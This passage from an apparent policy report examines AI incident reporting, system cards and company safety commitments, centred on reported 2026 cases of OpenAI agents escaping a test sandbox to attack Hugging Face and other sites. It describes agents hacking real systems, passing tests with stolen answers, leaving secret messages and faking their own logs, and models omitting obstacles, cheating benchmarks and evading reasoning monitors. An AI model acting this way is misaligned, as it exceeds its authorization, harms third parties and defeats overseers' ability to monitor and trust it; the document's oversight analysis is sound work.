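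Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, stopped it, told law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and could see that it was an autonomous AI system, but not which model it used. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or one that anyone can download and run without restrictions. They did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

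OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had contained the attack days earlier, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If OpenAI had not come forward, the public record might still describe an attack by an unknown AI system. The police could perhaps have traced it eventually, but Hugging Face, which had more evidence than any other outsider, had not.

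OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity earlier, in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could have established how much the company knew before July, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem. OpenAI also supplied the computing for their analysis. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) puts it at about $400,000 in free credits, spent on a model from the same family as those in the attack.

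At the 10 August hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He acknowledged that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure rather than mandatory reporting.

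Bauer-Kahan thought that what the companies had volunteered was probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She is likely right, because the law requires so little detail in a report. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know after an incident like this one, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. A company could leave all of that out of a "short and plain statement" and still comply.

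### Whether the deception category applied

The attack killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category, on deception, could have required a report. KQED's summary of the law and the committee's background paper both leave out this category. Snow did not mention it at the hearing or say which threshold OpenAI had failed to meet.

Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions one by one. The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. Or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators' report in late August made deception much more plausible. According to Mission Local's summary, agents left one another secret messages and faked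 parts of their own activity logs.

The deception must also have taken place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, which does not necessarily test whether models will deceive their developer. If every evaluation counted, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant.

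The condition that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. A supporter of reporting could argue that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that OpenAI's agents had just done both. But the definition also sets the scale at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited losses and no injuries far below that. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, so the condition would have almost no effect if read loosely.

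The evidence from August strengthens the case for a report but doesn't settle it. A cautious company could have filed one, but a company that preferred not to could defend its silence, and the attorney general would need facts from inside the company to prove it wrong. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular, because a report is meant to give officials information, yet under this law the developer needs much of that information before anyone can say a report is due.

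New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word, so the three state laws rest on the same assumption and are not independent safeguards. If a developer's lawyers conclude that an incident falls outside the definition in one state, they will conclude the same in the other two.

Officials and legislators have drawn different lessons from the attack. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable aim for a law about catastrophes, but this was not an ordinary security lapse. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that the state can update SB 53 as threats change. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but in AGORA's copy the review covers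 only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

OpenAI asked for a stricter law on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but would probably not cover agents that deceive OpenAI's monitors without touching anyone else's systems, the kind of incident outsiders are least able to discover.

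### The other disclosures of 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It published the cases on 30 July and notified the organizations. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had left a test connected to the internet, although the model's instructions said it had no connection.

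Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report for that model even if people had been hurt.

Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. Google had disclosed nothing comparable when KQED surveyed the industry in July, but later made a disclosure too. KQED noted that a company that had disclosed nothing may still have had incidents.

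Mission Local reports that in September Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it, even though it had already spent weeks publicly explaining the July attack.

The people affected waited longest to be told in the Australian case. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to California's legal complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI became aware of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was at least ten weeks after the incident and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on the day in August.

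In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the attack within days and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI did. In the Australian case, OpenAI gave the notification and decided when to give it. SB 53's 15-day limit would not have made OpenAI act sooner, because nobody was hurt and it is as doubtful as in the Hugging Face case that the incident fits the law's deception category.

Anthropic's review is the most encouraging of these episodes, since nobody had accused the company of anything and the incidents it found could easily have stayed in its logs. But Anthropic searched the logs because a competitor had admitted to a similar problem, and the competitor admitted it after a victim had gone public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, quite possibly none of the July disclosures would have happened when they did.

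### Why the number of reports misleads

It is tempting to judge a reporting system by the number of reports it receives, but that number combines three quantities:

reports = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose developers have 50 incidents in one year, detect 80% of them and disclose half of those they detect. The authority receives 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 reports. The next year, developers have 100 incidents and still detect 80%, but disclose only one in eight of those, so the authority receives 100 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 10 reports. An official who sees only the reports will think the models have become safer, even though incidents have doubled.

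A regulator could just as easily mistake a rise in disclosed incidents for a decline in safety. Anthropic went from no disclosed break-ins to three because it searched its logs and found incidents that had already happened. Treating that increase as a sign of worsening safety would penalize the company for improving its detection.

The true number of incidents may be much larger than the public one. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. Only a handful of incidents had become widely known. The two numbers can't be used to calculate OpenAI's disclosure rate, because the 80 are not all confirmed attacks and many may have been minor. But the figure does show how much a company can know about its own incidents that doesn't appear in its reports. It also leaves out any incidents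 that OpenAI failed to detect.

A second count would help if it came from people who don't depend on the developers, such as victims, hosting companies and security response teams. Suppose they catch one incident in five, whether or not developers report it. In the first year of the example, their list has 10 of the 50 incidents, and developers reported about 4 of those 10. In the second year, it has 20 of the 100, and developers reported only about 2 of those 20. Officials don't know the true totals, but they can see that the share of listed incidents that developers reported fell from 40% to 10%.

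They can then estimate the totals by dividing the number of developers' reports by that coverage. This gives 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 incidents for the first year and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for the second. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

The method works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. The most conspicuous incidents will tend to be on both, which makes the developers' coverage look too high and the estimated total too low. Incidents that never leave a company's network can't appear on the outside list. Small numbers also make the result unstable. If 3 of the 20 incidents matched instead of 2, the estimate for the second year would drop from 100 to about 67. If coverage fell, someone would have to inspect the developers' logs to find out whether they had stopped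 looking for incidents or stopped reporting them.

Cal OES could try a rough version of this. Snow told the hearing that the office's cybersecurity center works directly with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, so it can hear about attacks from the victims' side. Outsiders will find it harder. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so they won't be able to match those incidents with their own list. If the first report has very few incidents, readers will not know whether little went wrong or most of what did fell outside the definition.

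### The five questions

| Question | California's SB 53 | The EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies? | The developer, under a definition that excludes most incidents without casualties | The developer, under a broader definition |
| Who holds the evidence? | The developer; a victim holds some if there is one | The same |
| Who writes the account? | The developer, in a short statement | The developer |
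| Who can check it? | Cal OES, if it learns of the incident another way; the attorney general in an investigation | The AI Office, which can request more information |
| What follows refusal? | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state can show that a report was due | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A penalty for refusing to report gives incident reporting laws an advantage over voluntary testing, which developers can decline without penalty. It deters companies from hiding clearly reportable incidents, such as those involving deaths. California's penalty did little to compel disclosure of the incidents that developers actually disclosed in 2026, because the state did not consider them reportable. Europe's reporting duty depends less on goodwill once a company has found an incident and traced it to its model. Until then, both laws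 depend on how hard the company looks for incidents and their causes.

### What withdrawal would look like

A developer could withdraw openly by announcing that it will report only what the law requires. In California, it could then file no reports for years without breaking the law. It could also refuse to let outside investigators in after an incident, or decline to say whether its models were behind an attack that a victim had made public.

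A company that quietly withdrew from voluntary incident reporting would probably start by doing less to detect incidents. It could stop searching old test logs, keep logs for a shorter time, or take longer to establish whether an intrusion came from its own agents. It would not be concealing incidents this way, because it would not know about them. Later, its lawyers could class more incidents as part of an evaluation, and it could publish a paragraph about an incident instead of a technical report.

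Developers have a motive to underreport incidents. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. The attorney general alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. They can both be right, and a competitor's lawyers could still advise their client to count fewer incidents. Aviation regulators limit this problem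 by shielding people who report their own mistakes from some penalties.

The number of reports is a poor indicator for these reasons, but outsiders can track two things that are harder for a developer to control. One is who reveals an incident first. If victims and journalists reveal more incidents and companies' own reviews reveal fewer, developers are either detecting less or disclosing less. The other is how long after an incident the victim hears from the developer. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the intrusion ended, when the victim had already gone public, while Australia waited at least ten weeks to be notified.

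## Model cards and system cards

Model cards and system cards give the public its most regular view of frontier AI. They usually come out with the model, and anyone can read them, whereas incident reports appear only after something has gone wrong. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes the cards they proposed as short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Frontier developers' system cards are now far longer, but the company that sells the model still writes them.

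### What a card of 2026 contains

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The card also covers a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It starts with a change log and a safety overview, followed by sections on training data and OpenAI's internal use of the two models. In the "preparedness assessment", OpenAI decides whether each model has reached the company's "High" or "Critical" threshold for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Other sections cover safeguards and the threats they are meant to stop.

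Several of the results are unflattering. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's findings that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had fallen in testing. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

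Outside testers contribute a small part of a model card or system card. In the first 70 pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which precede the preparedness chapter, UK AISI has two sections and Apollo Research has one, and together they fill about four pages.

### Who can back up each statement

Readers of a card have to rely on OpenAI for some statements much more than for others.

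| What OpenAI reports about GPT-6.2 | Who else can support it |
|---|---|
| The models omit known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Any customer, by giving the old and new models the same tasks |
| OpenAI has applied its strongest safeguards yet | Any customer, for the released versions; SecureBio, for some biological requests before release |
| Both models reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | UK AISI, in part, because Astra took over its simulated company network |
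| Both models reach the High threshold for biology and chemistry | SecureBio, in part, from its own tests of Astra |
| Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement | Customers can test its research skills, but only OpenAI can see how much it speeds up OpenAI's research |
| Astra is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning | Only testers to whom OpenAI gives the full reasoning |
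| What the training data contained, and how OpenAI controls the models internally | Nobody without access to OpenAI's records |

Once a model is on sale, customers can check a lot about how it behaves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself and controls the findings. If a developer claimed in its card that a model rarely cheats, a result like Google's would show within weeks that the claim was false.

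Some faults are invisible to customers, however. OpenAI protects GPT-6.2 Astra in two layers. The model itself should refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers should block whatever gets past it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had access to the model from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested with the classifiers off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every one. All the versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a customer could not have discovered that the model itself rarely did.

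Some statements that rest on OpenAI's word alone, such as the admissions about evasion and omitted obstacles, are still fairly credible because a company gains little by inventing bad news about its own product. Readers have more reason to worry about omissions, since they can't tell whether a card lacks bad results because there were none or because the company left them out. Even a card written honestly can be wrong if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

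### How a card can weaken without disappearing

The most basic failure is to publish no card. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, according to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4*, a repost of a Fortune story. A year earlier, in Seoul, the company had committed to being transparent about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would follow. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Google and OpenAI had also released models in 2025 before publishing their cards.

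Part of a card can be published late. Anthropic had published the card for Claude Opus 4.6 by 6 February 2026 but did not publish a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model until 10 February, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. The delay was short, though the entry includes no reason for it, and readers can see it because Anthropic lists its changes. A developer that wanted to be less open could stop keeping a changelog, and few people would notice.

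Developers can also run fewer new tests for a card by relying on earlier assessments. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the later model. If developers did this more often, they would do fewer full assessments and rely on each one for more models.

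A correct test result can still mislead if the card doesn't describe the method. Suppose an attacker who hides instructions in a web page fools a model in 2% of attempts. If the attacker can try 15 times, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. A developer could truthfully publish either number. Gray Swan states that its figures for this kind of attack allow up to 15 attempts, but readers of a card that gave only "2%" would have to guess how many attempts the figure covered. Comparing cards from different companies is even harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that comparable transparency reports need evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

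A developer can change the standard a model is judged against without changing the tests. Before Claude Opus 4.8, a model met the threshold in Anthropic's threat model for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people trying to build them. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-class human experts, which is harder. Zvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic described this change as a revision in its safety policy but as a "clarification" in the card, and he considers it a weakening. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new threshold, but someone who read only the card would probably underestimate the change.

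A card published on time also does not show that outside testing has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the day Mythos 5.1 launched without a test by UK AISI. Someone tracking only whether Anthropic published its cards on time would have missed this interruption.

The largest gap concerns models that no customer can use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on internal deployment, but it covers two models that were about to go on sale. In September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers got only a few sentences about Astra, compared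 with a long card for the models OpenAI considered safe enough to sell.

Employees sometimes fill this gap. In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed how they reached their answers or given monitors misleading explanations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither reply included test results that the public could compare with the employees' accounts.

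### What audits of disclosure have found

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which audits what developers disclose. They score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages of people who label its data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024 and, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 37 in the first edition in 2023. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

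The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Without those two, the average would have been about 45. But neither change easily accounts for the largest individual falls, Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). The stricter indicators applied to every company, so at least part of these two falls probably reflects what Meta and Mistral chose to publish.

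Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If so, competition and custom cannot be relied on to keep disclosure at its present level. Mistral's score, for example, fell sharply between two editions of the index.

The Index measures what companies disclose, not whether it is true. A company that published the wrong wage for its data workers could earn the same point as one that published the right one. The scores are also weak evidence of safety, because a company can be open about a dangerous model. A planner can use the Index to see what companies have stopped publishing, but would need other evidence to check whether what they still publish is accurate.

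A second audit, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, looked only at safety results. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models had a published safety result that the auditors could match to that specific model, and only nine had one published at or before launch. The auditors found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

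These numbers depend heavily on the counting rules, which Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) sets out. The auditors ignored general statements that a company had tested a model. They also counted each size and version separately, and did not apply a main model's results to its variants. A developer that published one thorough card for a family of ten models would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, and it did not claim that the missing tests never took place. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. The more worrying finding, which does not depend on these rules, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

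### California's transparency report

SB 53 has made publication compulsory for frontier developers. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must publish a transparency report no later than the moment they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
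- the languages and the kinds of output that the model supports;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

A developer above the law's revenue threshold must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies the law.

If xAI released a new frontier model today the way it released Grok 4, it would break this law as well as a pledge. The law also gives some legal backing to the truth of a card, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. But an analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and each company still chooses which risks to test for, how to test and how much detail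 to put in a summary.

A large developer that published only the legal minimum could fit its report on one page. The report could state, for example, that the model came out on 3 March, writes text in 40 languages and is meant for office work. It could add that the company had assessed cyber and biological risks under its framework and found them acceptable with the safeguards in place, and that one outside organization had taken part. The developer would not have to report what that organization found, because the law requires it to disclose only the extent of the organization's involvement. It could also leave out most of what the GPT-6 Astra card contains, including the pages on false answers, health advice, users under 18 and deception in ordinary office tasks. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could publish just a few lines, with nothing about risk.

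Developers don't have to publish a report on models they keep inside the company. The law requires one only when a developer "deploys" a model, which in AGORA's copy of the text means making it available to a third party for use, modification or combination with other software. For internal risk, large developers send Cal OES only confidential summaries, and they can set another reasonable schedule in place of the quarterly one.

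A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it is to establish that a developer has violated its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card (Fortune, 2026). According to the card, a model with high cyber risk needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI thus interpreted its own rule in the same document it used to report its compliance.

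The September complaint concerned risk tiers missing from OpenAI's cards. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had set out tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September assigned no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described another policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

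The complaint is more convincing about the missing tier assignments than about missing evidence. The GPT-6 Astra card has long chapters on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, and both bear directly on loss of control. But under the framework, a model's tier determines which safeguards it needs, so without the tier an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it had promised. The Midas Project could at least raise the question because the card and the framework were both public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

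### The five questions

| Question | Voluntary system card | California's transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies? | There is no duty | The law, for new frontier models on the market; the developer judges which modifications are substantial |
| Who holds the evidence? | The developer, though anyone can test a released model | The same |
| Who writes the account? | The developer, sometimes with sections on outside tests | The developer |
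| Who can check it? | Customers and outside testers, for part of it | The same people, and the attorney general in an investigation |
| What follows refusal? | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation for a missing report; nothing for a short one that meets the minimum |

### The reasons for holding back

Developers give security, misuse and trade secrets as their three main reasons for keeping details out of a card. California law accepts all three in some form, allowing a company to redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the text should still exist if an investigator asks for it.

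Concerns about security and misuse justify withholding methods of attack, such as the prompts that defeated a safeguard, because attackers would copy them. They don't justify withholding the fact that the safeguard failed, how many attempts it took or who found the problem. After OpenAI had supplied a better version, SecureBio published the weakness it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra without giving a method for exploiting it. OpenAI also states publicly that the model has reached its High threshold for biology, so it evidently doesn't think the overall verdict helps attackers much.

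Some safeguards rely partly on secrecy. Anthropic limited how well Claude Fable 5 would help people build competing frontier models and, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread about the *System Card*, made these limits invisible to the user. A visible refusal would have prompted people to look for a way around it. But a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake, so outsiders can hardly check what Anthropic says about the limits. Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) that an earlier text had described an initial version of these safeguards. Confidential testing by an outside assessor could replace public detail about such safeguards.

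The trade-secret argument is strongest for training data. In December 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires a high-level summary of the data used to train a generative AI system. According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, xAI argues that companies invest in finding good sources that their competitors don't use, and that a source loses much of its value once competitors know about it. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who oppose the suit, reply in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that the law requires only a general description, much like the ingredients on a food label. Both sides have a point, because the law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers. But IBM is not among the eight companies in the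 California report's list of frontier models, so its data may be worth less to competitors.

None of this gives a company much reason to hide the results of safety tests. A competitor gains little from learning that a model evades its monitors. Such a result could still embarrass the company or delay a sale, but SB 53 does not permit redaction for either reason.

SpaceXAI's suit could nevertheless affect safety reports, because the company also claims that compulsory disclosure violates its right to free speech. A trial judge refused to block the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the appeal judges test the law. Under "strict scrutiny", the standard SpaceXAI wants, few disclosure laws would survive, and SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois could be struck down.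 The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). If the company wins on those broad grounds, American developers could again legally release a model without a card, even if they had promised to publish one.

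## Public commitments and company safety frameworks

Public commitments usually cover models that a company has yet to build, unlike system cards, which describe existing ones. Frontier developers have made four major joint pledges since 2023, and many have also written their own safety frameworks. None of the joint pledges has legal force, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

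### Four pledges in three years

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | Publish a safety framework and manage severe risks under it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
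| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | 10, with six governments | Let independent experts evaluate models, warn of serious incidents, be able to shut models down |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, three of the eight companies on the California report's list of noteworthy frontier models, signed none.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of signatories to the first pledge. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

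The 2023 pledge also left out many models. The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released something slightly weaker than GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. This extended the pledge to companies behind the leaders, but still left out smaller and cheaper models, however many people used them.

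The Seoul commitments brought in companies from more countries, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. xAI, which had not signed the White House text, also joined. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The White House Accord is a single page, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Its formal title, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company promises to

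- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

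The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. None of the four promises requires a company to publish anything, so if an auditor found a serious fault, the board committee would know, but the public and the government might not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and it creates no new legal duties.

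The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, gives the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; four civil society groups; and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. The US Treasury secretary and Britain's prime minister took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the Canadian list. Japan's position is less clear, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it as an endorser and the Canadian list does not.

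The Paris text covers more of what outsiders need than the Accord does. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. That would partly solve the problem of comparing system cards. The governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. But Libnanews (2026) reported that the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions.

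### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. The eight commitments don't define success, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a program to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

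They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, supplementing their own search with an AI search tool. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

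The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no judgments, or 75.6%. The study calls this substantial agreement, but the companies earned about half of the available points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. Given how often the scorers disagreed, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

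The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities and safety | 64% |
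| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
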